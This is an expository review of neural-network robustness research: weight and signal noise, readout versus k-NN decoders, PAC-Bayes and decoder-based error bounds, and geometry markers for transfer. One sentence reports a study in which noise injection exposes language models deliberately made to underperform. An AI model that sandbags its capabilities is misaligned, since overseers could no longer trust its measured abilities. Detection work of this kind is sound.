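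Noise proportional to each individual weight avoids this, but it never disturbs a weight of zero, and it depends on the choice of axes. Where no nonlinear step separates two layers, the representation and the weights that read it can be rotated together without changing the scores. For example, readout weights of (1, 0) and a representation of (20, 0) give a score of 20, as do rotated weights of (0.71, 0.71) and a rotated representation of (14.1, 14.1). Relative noise adds an error of 20σ to the score before the rotation and 14.1σ after it. It is sensible to run both absolute and relative noise, and to distrust any ranking of networks or layers that appears with only one of them.

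### A k-NN decoder and a readout under the same noise

Göring and colleagues compared a network's readout with a k-NN decoder. They added absolute Gaussian noise to every trainable parameter of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with ten random draws at each of 17 noise levels. The decoder gave each of 10,000 images the majority label of its five nearest neighbours among 40,000 fixed reference images.

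At σ = 0.01, the decoder was 84% accurate and the network 67%. At the same noise level, the decoder was also more accurate than the network when the activation function was different or the training labels were corrupted, but the size of the gap varied widely. It was 2 points when 40% of the labels were corrupted and 46 points for a network with tanh activations. Göring and colleagues conclude that the linear readout is consistently the more fragile component, and give this as a reason why error guarantees that rely on adding noise to the weights can be loose.

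Whether that conclusion follows depends on which network produced the representations of the reference images. If they came from the clean network, the decoder was as outdated as the readout, and its advantage would be impressive. If the noisy network reprocessed them, the decoder adapted to the noise and the readout didn't. Göring and colleagues don't say which they did in this experiment, but their general definition of the decoder uses the same network for the reference and query images, which suggests they reprocessed the reference images with each noisy network.

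Suppose a representation is a single number, equal to −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, and the readout answers "dog" above 0. If noise in an earlier layer adds 1.5 to every representation, cats move to 0.5 and dogs to 2.5, so the readout answers "dog" for both.

| Classifier | Adapted to the noisy network? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original readout, threshold at 0 | No | 50% |
| k-NN decoder with the old reference representations | No | 50% |
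| k-NN decoder with new reference representations | Yes | 100% |
| Refitted linear probe, threshold at 1.5 | Yes | 100% |

The noise did not damage the information. Both classifiers that adapted to it were perfectly accurate, while the two that did not adapt performed at chance, whether or not they were linear.

The fair comparison would therefore be with a refitted linear probe, which is linear like the readout but can adapt like the decoder. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also uses a final-layer probe to judge the representation separately from the network's own classifier. If a refitted probe also reached about 84% at σ = 0.01, the gap would come from outdated or noisy readout weights, not from linear classifiers being more fragile than k-NN. If the probe stayed near 67%, the noise would have destroyed much of the linear structure while leaving neighbouring images mostly in the same class.

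The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of noise in the readout from those of noise in earlier layers. If the representations had a length of around 20, as in the earlier calculation, noise of 0.01 in the readout would flip only about 4% of answers at a margin of 0.5, and fewer at larger margins. Most of the network's loss would then come from a mismatch between the altered representations and the old readout. Göring and colleagues don't report those lengths, a test with noise in the readout alone, or whether they re-estimated the batch-normalisation values.

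The reference and query images both come from CIFAR-10's training set, so neither figure measures accuracy on new images. Training pulls the representations of images with the same label together, which may help the decoder more on these images than on unfamiliar ones. The main curve also comes from a single trained network, and the ten draws of noise don't measure how much another training run would differ. Some of the range from 2 to 46 points may reflect the scale of the weights, since noise with σ = 0.01 can be larger relative to the weights in some networks than in others.

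### Easy and hard tasks

Two networks can be equally accurate before the noise and differ greatly after it. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, trained small networks, each with a single hidden layer of 64 units, to tell apart two classes of images. Their easy task on handwritten digits was 0 against 7, and their hard one was 7 against 9. They chose the pairs by how similar the images look, and did the same for a set of clothing pictures. (They call their changes to the weights "probes", but they didn't fit any linear probes.)

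The researchers added a random number between −a and a to every weight and repeated the experiment with 100 trained networks per task. The networks for the easy tasks tolerated much more noise than those for the hard ones. Other hidden-layer sizes and activation functions gave similar results.

The readout calculation suggests that the easy task is more robust because clearly different classes usually allow larger margins, which take more noise to reverse. This is only a plausible explanation, because Jankowski and colleagues didn't measure margins. The size of the weights could also play a part, because the noise wasn't scaled to them. On the digits, the easy task produced smaller weights than the hard one, so the same noise was proportionally larger, which makes the easy task's greater robustness more convincing. On the clothing pictures, the easy task produced larger weights, so scale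 could account for some of the difference in robustness.

They also tested binarised networks, in which every weight becomes +1 or −1 according to its sign. Binarising reduced accuracy to about chance on the hard task, while networks for the easy task remained fairly accurate. Adding a moderate amount of noise before binarising improved accuracy. Noise much smaller than the standard deviation of the weights did not help, and much larger noise reduced accuracy to near chance. Jankowski and colleagues describe the useful range only relative to the weights, without exact limits.

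The benefit depends on the signs of small weights. Binarising gives a weight of 0.001 the same influence as a weight of 0.5, so many connections that hardly mattered become influential. Noise mostly changes the signs of these small weights. With a = 0.1, a weight of 0.01 has a 45% chance of changing sign, a weight of 0.09 has a 5% chance, and a weight above 0.1 never does. Accuracy rose in the same way when Jankowski and colleagues deliberately flipped the signs of a fraction of the smallest weights, and removing the smallest weights helped too. They suggest that both changes suppress unreliable signs, but caution that the result doesn't mean the small weights are especially important.

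An experiment with relative noise, which multiplies a chosen fraction of the smallest weights by random numbers between −a and a, supports this account. Binarised networks for the hard digit task improved when the noise was applied to the smallest 70% of the weights. At 90%, every kind of network lost accuracy quickly, because the noise was also changing important weights.

Noise did not benefit any ordinary, unbinarised network in these experiments, so a rise in accuracy under noise is a sign that something was already suppressing the network's performance. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) found in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that noise can also raise the score of a model that someone has made to underperform.

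Jankowski and colleagues propose measuring how hard a task is by how much accuracy a network loses when its weights are binarised. Across pairs of digits, this loss closely tracked the loss from shuffling the sizes of the weights while keeping every sign in place (a rank correlation of 0.96), so the two disturbances damage the same networks. Some agreement was likely, though, because both discard the sizes of individual weights and keep their signs.

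### Noise in early and late layers

Adding noise to one layer at a time shows where a network is most sensitive. In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) studied noise in the signals between neurons rather than in the weights. Their networks classified handwritten digits and had one to three hidden layers of 20 neurons. Noise in the first hidden layer reduced accuracy more than the same noise in the last one. Maksimov and colleagues attribute this to the later weights, which can amplify the noise as it passes through.

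Adding strong noise after the activation function of a network with one hidden layer reduced accuracy from about 94% to 31.6% when the noise was absolute and to 47.8% when it was proportional to each neuron's output. The comparison isn't quite even, because the outputs in these networks lie between 0 and 1, so proportional noise is always smaller than absolute noise at the same setting.

Noise added before the activation function did less harm than noise added after it. Weight noise is the milder kind in this respect because it changes the sum that enters the activation function. For a layer with input h, absolute noise in the weights adds an error with standard deviation σ‖h‖ to each unit's sum.

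A draw of weight noise stays fixed across images, while signal noise takes new values for each one. Weight noise therefore produces a single altered network, and a refitted probe can learn its representations. Refitting helps much less with signal noise, because only the noise's average effect stays constant from image to image. Hardware whose signals fluctuate from moment to moment so needs a different experiment from hardware that stores slightly wrong weights.

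Jankowski and colleagues found a similar pattern across layers in a version of DistilBERT trained to find names in text. DistilBERT is a small language model with about 65 million parameters. They disturbed six of its layers one at a time. Binarising one of the earliest layers severely lowered the model's score, while the deepest layers could be binarised with little or no loss. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights gave the same general pattern.

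They note that a disturbance near the input affects every later layer. They attribute the later layers' robustness partly to DistilBERT's residual connections, which carry signals past a damaged layer. The score of the whole model can't show whether the damaged early layers lost information or passed it on in a form that the later layers couldn't use. Refitting probes at each layer of the damaged model would help distinguish these possibilities.

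### Random noise and directed changes

People usually change a trained network's weights by training it further on new data or by rounding the weights to save memory. These changes aren't random, so results from random noise don't necessarily apply to them.

A random change to the weights isn't equivalent to a directed change of the same overall size, because random noise spreads over an enormous number of directions. In a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters, adding noise with σ = 0.01 to each weight produces a change of total length about 34, but it typically moves the weights by only 0.01 along any single direction chosen in advance. Fine-tuning concentrates its changes in directions that affect the loss on its training data. An update of length 0.01 entirely along one sensitive direction can have as much effect in that direction as noise more than three thousand times as long.

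Quantisation, which rounds weights to a limited set of values, comes closer to random noise. If the allowed values are a distance Δ apart, the rounding errors lie between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 and have a standard deviation of about 0.29Δ. For weights between −0.5 and 0.5, that is about 0.001 with 8-bit rounding (256 values) and 0.019 with 4-bit rounding (16 values). Adding random noise of the same size gives a first estimate of the damage, but the estimate becomes unreliable when the spacing is wide compared with the weights, because the error then depends strongly on each weight's value. In the extreme case of a binarised network, extra random noise can even help, as the digit experiments showed.

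Fine-tuning can also damage a network selectively, which we have no particular reason to expect from random noise. Ruiz and colleagues trained Pi0, a robot-control model that takes camera images and written instructions, on ten tasks in sequence. They repeated this for four sets of tasks, saving the weights after each task. They drew half of every training batch from stored examples of earlier tasks to prevent forgetting.

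This worked in familiar scenes. Average success on a task after later training was between 2.6 points lower and 3.6 points higher than just after the model had learned it, depending on the set. In altered scenes, such as those with a new camera angle or different lighting, success fell by an average of 16 to 48 points. It had already been lower in these scenes when the model first learned the tasks. The stored examples all came from familiar scenes, so training rewarded preserving performance only in those scenes.

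Linear probes suggest that much of the information survived in the altered scenes. For each set of saved weights, Ruiz and colleagues fitted probes on familiar scenes to predict the position of the robot's gripper and of the object it was handling. They tested these probes on both familiar and altered scenes, and also fitted new ones on the altered scenes. R² was lowest for the original probes on altered scenes in 96.6% of cases for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. Refitting usually recovered part of the loss, but for the gripper, R² remained below its level on familiar scenes. The gripper is the easier target because the model receives the robot's own joint measurements.

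Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the representations of altered scenes still contain the information but no longer line up with those of familiar scenes. The probes support this conclusion for changes of scene, since each probe was fitted and tested with the same saved weights. They don't directly measure how further training affected the alignment. Measuring that would require fitting a probe with an early set of weights, testing it with a later set, and comparing it with a probe refitted with the later set. The study also covers only one model, one way of storing old examples and one random seed.

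Another measurement in the study does compare weights saved at different times. It scores how similar two sets of representations are, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the part of the model that processes images, the representations of altered scenes changed about as much as those of familiar scenes, and their similarity scores differed by at most 0.02. The difference was largest in the part that produces the robot's movements. Ruiz and colleagues treat the size of that difference with caution, because the recordings of familiar and altered scenes came from different versions of the model.

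### Combining noise with changed data

None of the random-noise experiments described here also changed the test data. The robot study comes closest, but its changes to the weights were directed, not random. Random noise and distribution shift could easily worsen each other's effects, and an experiment that varies both would show whether they do.

The design tests every noise level on both the original and the new data. Write A(σ, data) for accuracy at noise level σ. The extra loss that noise causes on the new data is

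extra loss = [A(0, new) − A(σ, new)] − [A(0, original) − A(σ, original)]

and the researcher computes it separately for the network's own readout and for refitted probes. These made-up results show how to read it:

| | Original data, no noise | Original data, noise | New data, no noise | New data, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own readout | 95% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Refitted probe | 95% | 93% | 85% | 82% |

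Noise lowers the readout's accuracy by 10 points on the original data and 25 on the new data, an extra loss of 15 points on the new data. For the refitted probe, the extra loss is only one point. The noise has hardly damaged the linearly available information for either dataset, and a new readout would recover most of the loss.

Some extra loss in the readout is likely even if the shift and the noise are unrelated. Suppose the network's top answer leads by a margin of 2 on familiar images and 0.5 on shifted ones, and the representations have length 20 on both. Readout noise of 0.02 almost never flips an answer on the familiar images, but it flips 19% of answers on the shifted ones. In a two-class task, some of those flips turn wrong answers into right ones, so an accuracy of 70% on the shifted images would fall to about 62%. The noise leaves the representations unchanged, so a refitted probe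 would correctly show no loss.

Refitting the probes requires equal numbers of labelled examples from both datasets and a separate fit for every noisy network on each dataset. Eight noise levels above zero and ten draws give 160 fits, which is feasible because each is a small convex problem. Using the same noisy networks for both datasets removes much of the draw-to-draw variation in the extra loss. The comparison also needs noise levels at which all four accuracies are well above chance. A ten-class network that scores 15% on the new data can lose only five points before it reaches chance, so its extra loss would look misleadingly small or even negative.

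One could also fit a probe on the noisy network's representations of the original data and test it on the new data. This would help someone whose network's weights have degraded and who, as is often the case, has labels only for the original data. If the probe does as well on the new data as one refitted on that data, they can repair the readout with the labels they have. If it does much worse, they will also need labels from the new data.

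## Forecasting errors on new data from measurements on familiar data

Every test described so far needs examples from the changed situation, and most need labels for them. A forecast from familiar data would be more useful because it could warn of errors before anyone had collected such examples. Researchers have tried to make one from the amount of noise that a network's weights tolerate, the errors of a simple decoder on held-out images, and the shapes that classes form in representation space. The guarantees based on noise and on the decoder cover only fresh examples from the original distribution. Of these three measurements, researchers have used only class shapes to forecast performance under a shift, in which the classes were new.

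### An error limit from noise tolerance

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") turn tolerance to weight noise into an upper limit on error. For large networks, such limits are often vacuous, meaning that they come out at 100% or more. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained useful limits for networks with far more parameters than training examples. One of their networks had a single hidden layer of 600 units, 471,000 parameters in total, and learned from 55,000 images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The method works as follows:

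1. Before looking at the training data, choose a probability distribution P over the weights, called the prior. Dziugaite and Roy used a Gaussian centred on the network's random starting weights, with the same variance λ for every weight.
2. Train the network, then choose a second Gaussian, Q, centred close to the trained weights and with a separate variance for each one. Drawing weights from Q amounts to adding noise to the trained network.
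3. Measure ê, the average training error of networks drawn from Q.
4. Calculate KL(Q‖P), a measure of how far Q has moved from P.
5. Find the largest true error e that satisfies the inequality below.

kl(ê ‖ e) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of training examples, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. The left side compares two error rates:

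kl(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Dziugaite and Roy tuned Q by gradient descent to minimise the limit. Wider noise lowers KL(Q‖P) but causes more training errors, so the best Q balances the two.

KL(Q‖P) is a sum of costs, one for each weight. If Q gives a weight the centre w and variance s, and its starting value was w₀, the cost is

½ [(s + (w − w₀)²)/λ − 1 + ln(λ/s)]

A weight that stays at its starting value and tolerates noise as wide as the prior adds nothing to the penalty. If it tolerates noise only a tenth as wide, it adds 1.8. If all 471,000 weights added that much, the total would be about 850,000, or more than 15 per training image, and the upper limit on the error rate would be practically 100%. The actual total was 5,144, an average of 0.011 per weight.

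Under the noise from Q, the network's training error was 2.8%. The terms for the confidence level and the choice of λ add about 27 to the 5,144, so the right side of the inequality is 5,171/54,999, or 0.094. The largest e that satisfies kl(0.028 ‖ e) ≤ 0.094 is 0.161, so with a probability of at least 96.5%, the true error of the noisy network is at most 16.1%. On test images, the error was 3.4% for the noisy network and 1.8% for the original.

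Held-out images would have given a limit of around 3%, so nobody would use this method just to measure a network's accuracy. The aim is to explain why a network with so many parameters generalises at all. The guarantee applies to a network that draws new noise for every prediction, not to the network people would normally use.

### Why researchers expected flat minima to generalise

At a flat minimum, the weights tolerate wide noise, so KL(Q‖P) is small and so is the limit on error. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made a related argument in 1997 in terms of description length. At a flat minimum, a few digits per weight can describe a working network, and a short description has little room for the peculiarities of individual training examples. The description must be longer at a sharp minimum because small rounding errors would ruin the network. Keskar and colleagues later found that training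 with large batches tended to lead to sharper minima and worse test accuracy.

Dziugaite and Roy's best evidence for the idea comes from random labels. They trained the same 600-unit network on labels chosen by coin flip, and it reached a training error of 0.7% and, as expected, a test error of 50.8%. KL(Q‖P) rose to 201,131, from 5,144 with the true labels, and the bound became vacuous. Both networks had nearly perfect training accuracy, but the one that had memorised its labels tolerated less weight noise than the one that had learned something general.

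The limit is harder to use for choosing between networks with similar test errors. Of the six networks that Dziugaite and Roy trained on true labels, the one with the lowest test error (1.3%) had a limit of 20.1%. A network with a test error of 1.8% had the lowest limit, 16.1%, so choosing by the lowest limit would have meant picking a worse network. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that the limits for larger networks may be needlessly high, because the weights of a larger network can be rearranged in more ways without changing its predictions, and a single Gaussian accounts for only one of these arrangements.

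The readout may also make the limits loose, because a method that adds noise to every weight has to allow for the most fragile part of the network. Göring and colleagues argued this from their noise experiment.

### How fragile these measures are

The rescaling objection shows that flatness can change while a network's predictions stay the same. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that the problem is much wider. They call a measure fragile if a small change in training alters it drastically but hardly affects test error.

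Zhang and Louis's main example is the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each path from input to output and combines the results over all paths. It stays the same when one layer is scaled up and the next is scaled down to compensate, so it avoids the simplest objection to flatness. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, using training sets of 100 to 50,000 images. They changed only the optimiser, which is the algorithm that updates the weights, or its learning rate, which sets the size of the updates.

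| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily as the training set grows |
| Adam, 0.01 | Near 0.1, with both rises and falls |
| Adam, 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls by four orders of magnitude |

Test error barely differed between the three networks, even though path norm, a supposed measure of complexity, differed by up to a factor of a million between the first two.

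The path norm can also keep changing after the network has fitted all its training data. With SGD, the network reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 epochs (passes through the data), and the path norm then slowly declined. With Adam at the same learning rate, the network took about 114 epochs to reach 100%, and the path norm kept rising afterwards. Zhang and Louis think Adam keeps enlarging the network's scores after its predictions have settled.

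PAC-Bayes measures were less sensitive to the training settings, but had a different weakness. Zhang and Louis tested one that researchers regard as among the most reliable. For a given training recipe, its values for handwritten digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10 photographs were almost identical, although the networks' error rates were clearly different. Such a measure can't forecast which task a network will find hard. (Parameter counts were the most stable measures of all, since training doesn't affect them, so stability alone isn't worth much.)

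A bound can also be tight for an uninteresting reason. Lotfi and colleagues compress a network and then bound the error of the compressed version. Zhang and Louis separated the parts of this bound and found that the compressed network made many errors on its training data. As the training set grew, this training error rose towards the test error, while the KL term stayed almost flat. The bound was tight mainly because the compressed network's training error was close to the test error.

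One reply is that different optimisers produce different networks, so a good measure should reflect the differences. Zhang and Louis agree, and object only when the measure changes a lot while predictions and test error stay essentially the same. But two networks with the same accuracy on familiar images can have representations that differ greatly in how useful they are for new classes, as the experiments with class shapes below show. A measure that changes while test error stays constant might therefore have detected a real difference.

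That reply doesn't work for another of Zhang and Louis's tests. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of the weights before them. Zhang and Louis prove that training such a network with a steadily increasing learning rate and a matching penalty on the weights gives exactly the same predictions at every step as training it with an ordinary fixed rate. The increasing rate makes the weights grow enormously, so any measure based on their size grows too, even though the network's behaviour doesn't change on any data.

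Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the fall in error as the training set grew. But they estimate that probability with a Gaussian process, a stand-in for an infinitely wide network, without using the trained weights. The bound is therefore the same for every optimiser and can't show whether one particular trained network is worse than another.

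### A limit based on the representation

Zhang and Louis also worked with Göring and colleagues on a bound that starts from the errors of a k-NN decoder and does not use weights.

To certify a network trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, they divide these into five folds of 10,000. For each fold, they train a second network, the fold network, on the other 40,000 images. If the full network misclassifies an image, at least one of these statements must be true:

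- The decoder, using the fold network's representations, gives the wrong label.
- The fold network disagrees with the decoder.
- The full network disagrees with the fold network.

The full network's error rate can't exceed the sum of three rates: the decoder's error rate, the rate at which the decoder disagrees with the fold network, and the rate at which the fold network disagrees with the full network. Göring and colleagues measure the first two on the 10,000 held-out images and the third on the 10,000 test images, without using the test labels. The third rate shows how stable training is when a fifth of the data is missing.

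A rate measured on 10,000 images may be too low by chance, so each needs a statistical allowance. They replace a measured rate q with the largest p that satisfies kl(q ‖ p) ≤ c, where

c = [ln(G/δ) + ln(n + 1)] / n

Here n is the number of images, δ is 0.025, and G is the number of guarantees that have to hold at once. The decoder's errors and its disagreements are two quantities, each measured on five folds and for seven values of k, so G is 70 and c is 0.0017. For the disagreement between networks, G is 5 and c is 0.0015. For a ResNet-50, the calculation gives:

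| | Measured | With allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder error | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Decoder and fold network disagree | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Fold network and full network disagree | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Total, before rounding | 8.7% | 11.7% |

The published limit is 12.4%, which is 3.7 points above the measured total. The allowance accounts for 3.0 of those points, and the rest may come from differences between runs, because the limit is an average over three training runs. The network's test error was 4.3%, about 8 points below the limit. A ResNet-18 had a similar gap of 8.3 points, with a limit of 13.0% and a test error of 4.7%.

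These limits are tight by the standards of the field, but there are easier ways to get tighter ones. Someone with labels for the 10,000 test images could put the 4.3% into the same formula and get a limit of about 5.4%. Without those labels, they could use the fold network's own error on the held-out images and skip the decoder. If that error were 5%, the limit would be 6.3% plus 1.9% for stability, or about 8%. Using the decoder makes the limit looser but can help locate the cause of errors.

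For example, a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 had a test error of 37.1%, but its limit was 99.3%, which is nearly useless. The decoder contributed 43.7 points, the decoder's disagreement with the fold network 20.2, and the disagreement between the two networks 35.4. (These add up to the limit, so they seem to include the allowance.) The 35.4 points show that training on four fifths of the data produced a network with quite different predictions. Fitting a decoder or probe to only one of the networks couldn't have revealed that difference.

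### Double descent

The decomposition also offers an explanation of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets larger. The peak occurs near the size at which the network can just fit all its training labels. Göring and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of 16 widths, from the standard width to 32 times that width. They used CIFAR-10 with its correct labels and with 10% or 20% of the labels replaced at random.

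The decoder's error fell steadily as the networks got wider, but its disagreement with the network peaked at about the same width as the test error. Göring and colleagues conclude that the representation keeps improving throughout, and that the linear readout temporarily fails to use it.

The decoder's advantage may come from voting among 21 neighbours rather than from the readout's position in the network. Replacing 20% of the labels with random ones makes about 18% wrong, since one replacement in ten restores the correct class. A single neighbour is then quite likely to have a wrong label, but a wrong majority among the 21 is very unlikely if the errors are evenly spread. The readout has no such protection because it learns to fit every label, including the wrong ones. Refitting a linear probe with a suitable penalty would help show whether the readout's particular weights are at fault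 or the decoder benefits from voting.

### Destroying the class geometry

Göring and colleagues also tested whether a well-organised representation causes good generalisation or merely accompanies it. They trained networks with six hidden layers on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and added a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = average of cos²(r(xᵢ), r(xⱼ)) over pairs of different images with the same label

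The penalty acted on every hidden layer and pushed images of the same digit apart. It did not directly restrict the network's answers. It was off for the first 5 epochs, increased to full strength over the next 500, and stayed there until epoch 5,000.

Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards 10%, the level expected from guessing. The decoder's accuracy fell along with test accuracy. The same happened with four activation functions, though at different speeds.

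The networks could in principle have found a different solution, in which each representation contains one small number that gives the class and hundreds of large ones that vary at random from image to image. A representation's nearest neighbours would then mostly belong to other classes, and the penalty would be low, but a linear readout could still classify new images perfectly using the small number.

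The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can fit its training data perfectly with a representation that is useless for new images. It is weaker evidence that networks generalise specifically because they place images of the same class near each other. A strong penalty on every hidden layer could have damaged other useful structure, and Göring and colleagues did only one training run for each activation function, all on one dataset.

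### Testing the claim about distribution shift

For a frozen network pretrained on other data, the k-NN decoder is itself the classifier, so the limit includes only the decoder's error. Göring and colleagues use 80% of a labelled dataset as reference images and the other 20% to measure this error. The limit reflects what the network learned rather than its size. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 20.1% for a pretrained ResNet-18 and 65.8% for an untrained one with the same number of parameters.

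They also applied this to ImageNet-V2, the close copy of ImageNet that Kumar and colleagues used as a shifted test set, and concluded that the certificate extends to distribution shift. The table gives their results for the large version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder error | 20.9% | 37.5% |
| Certified limit | 23.1% | 43.0% |
| Gap | 2.2 points | 5.5 points |

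But the reference images for the second column also come from ImageNet-V2. The decoder therefore has labelled examples from the new data, like a refitted probe, and the data don't change between fitting and testing. The theorem doesn't cover cases where they do. To certify a carried-over decoder, a researcher would take the reference images from ImageNet and measure the error on ImageNet-V2. The same formula would work, but it would still need labelled images from the new dataset, so the result would measure the shift rather than forecast it.

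Göring and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the harder setting. The size of the evaluation set explains it better. With seven values of k and δ = 0.05,

c = [ln(7/0.05) + ln(n + 1)] / n

and the gap is roughly √(2c p(1 − p)), where p is the certified limit. A fifth of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is 10,000, but ImageNet-V2 has only 10,000 images in all, which leaves 2,000 for evaluation.

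| | Evaluation images | c | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 0.0014 | 2.2 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2,000 | 0.0063 | 5.5 points |
| ImageNet-V2 with a larger evaluation set | 10,000 | 0.0014 | 2.6 points |

Of the 3.3 extra points, 2.9 come from the smaller evaluation set. The other 0.4 come from the higher error rate, because chance variation is greater for rates closer to 50%.

The decoder's raw errors don't measure the shift alone either. It had an average of 40 reference images per class on ImageNet and 8 on ImageNet-V2, so some of the rise in error from 20.9% to 37.5% must come from having fewer neighbours of the right class. Running the decoder on ImageNet with only 8 reference images per class would show how much.

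### The shape of each class

Researchers use other measurements on familiar data to try to predict how useful a representation will be for classes the network has never seen. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compare these measurements to medical markers such as blood pressure, which helped doctors predict disease before anyone understood the mechanism. They measure success under shift by the accuracy of a linear probe refitted on the new classes.

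A simple marker of this kind is the participation ratio, which estimates the number of directions in which a class varies. If the variances along its principal components are v₁, v₂ and so on, it equals

(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. This measure weights all images in a class equally, although those near the boundary with another class matter more for classification.

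Chou and colleagues prefer markers that take the boundary into account. They treat each class as the region spanned by its representations, and project all the classes onto a random set of directions. With enough directions, a linear boundary can still separate the classes. Let N be the smallest number of directions for which this works at least half the time. For P classes, N is given by

N = P D / (Ψ (1 + 1/R²))

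D is the effective dimension, which counts the directions in which a class varies, giving more weight to the points that determine the boundary. R is the effective radius, the spread within a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Ψ is the effective utility, a number between 0 and 1 that falls when a network has compressed the variation within its classes without making them easier to separate.

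The software library PyTorch offers two sets of trained weights for the image classifier MobileNet. On pairs of ImageNet classes, the older weights have D = 13.07 and Ψ = 0.956, and the newer ones have D = 10.06 and Ψ = 0.924. If R were 1 for both, N would be 13.7 for the older weights and 10.9 for the newer ones. The newer weights separate the ImageNet classes more easily and are more accurate on ImageNet (75.3% against 74.0%). But refitted probes did better with the older weights on seven of nine other datasets.

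Chou and colleagues propose that too much compression discards features that new classes need, which is much the same explanation as for the tunnel effect. They link this to shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, but they didn't test whether networks with low markers rely on shortcuts more.

### The CIFAR-10 sweep

Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with nine architectures, varying the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. A typical combination of architecture and optimiser had 16 settings with three random seeds each, or 48 networks. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. Chou and colleagues then refitted probes on CIFAR-100 or shrunken ImageNet pictures.

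A conference slide by Chou and colleagues gives the correlation between each marker and probe accuracy for 16 combinations of architecture, optimiser and new dataset. These are some of them, all with CIFAR-100 as the new dataset:

| Architecture and optimiser | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Participation ratio | Effective dimension | Effective utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
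| VGG-19, SGD | −0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| VGG-13, SGD | −0.49 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| VGG-19, AdamW | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Across all 16, the correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.95 for effective dimension and from 0.62 to 0.94 for effective utility, so higher values of both went with better probes on new classes. (A sentence on the slide reverses this, but the slide's figures agree with the paper's.) For test accuracy on CIFAR-10, the correlation ranged from −0.96 to 0.76. Among the VGG-19s trained with SGD, the networks that did better on CIFAR-10 almost always had worse representations for CIFAR-100.

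The consistent sign is more convincing than the individual correlations. Three networks that differ only in their random seed aren't three independent tests of a training setting, so the reported significance is overstated. Chou and colleagues also compared 18 markers and picked the two they recommend after seeing these results, so it is important to test those two on other networks.

The markers also work only among networks that have learned their original task about equally well. Untrained networks have a very high manifold dimension too, but their representations generalise poorly. A high dimension can mean that a network has preserved useful variation or that it has learned nothing, and telling which requires its accuracy on familiar data.

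### Choosing between pretrained networks

For a test on other networks, Chou and colleagues took 20 ImageNet architectures for which PyTorch offers two sets of weights. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. When one set's effective dimension and effective utility were both higher by more than the combined standard errors, they predicted that it would be better for new classes. Otherwise they made no prediction. They checked the predictions with refitted probes on nine datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

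The paper's table gives predictions for 14 architectures, and they were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, but that figure covers a different set of comparisons, since 37.22% corresponds to 67 of 180, or all 20 architectures on nine datasets. On the 14 architectures in the table, choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right in 40 of 126 comparisons (32%), so the markers' advantage is slightly larger when both methods are compared on the same set.

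The markers look less impressive when compared with a rule of always choosing the older weights, which would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The markers favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, so they differed from this rule only on a wide version of ResNet-50. There they favoured the newer weights and were right on eight of nine datasets, which gave them seven more correct comparisons than the rule. The markers did provide information, because nobody would have known in advance to prefer the older weights. But if PyTorch's newer weights share a training recipe that harms transfer, the results for the other 13 architectures are closer to one success repeated many times than to 13 separate successes.

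Counting wins also hides the size of the differences. For one RegNet network, the older weights scored 0.4 points lower on pets and 13.8 points higher on aircraft. Each counts as one comparison, but a user would care much more about the second.

The predictions failed for the two largest networks in the table, both vision transformers. Based on the markers, the older weights should have done better for both, but they did so on only one of nine datasets for the larger transformer and four of nine for the other. Unusually, the "older" weights here are general pretrained features with a linear readout for ImageNet, while the "newer" ones come from fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet. Fine-tuning lowered both markers, as one would expect from the theory of compression, but it mostly improved the features for other datasets. The prediction held on seven of nine datasets for a smaller transformer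 with the same two kinds of weights.

The choice of marker doesn't seem critical. The alternatives that Chou and colleagues tried, including the participation ratio and measures from research on the tunnel effect, were right between 62% and 76% of the time, alone or in pairs. Some did slightly better than the recommended pair. Always choosing the older weights gives accuracy in the same range, so this test can't show which marker is best.

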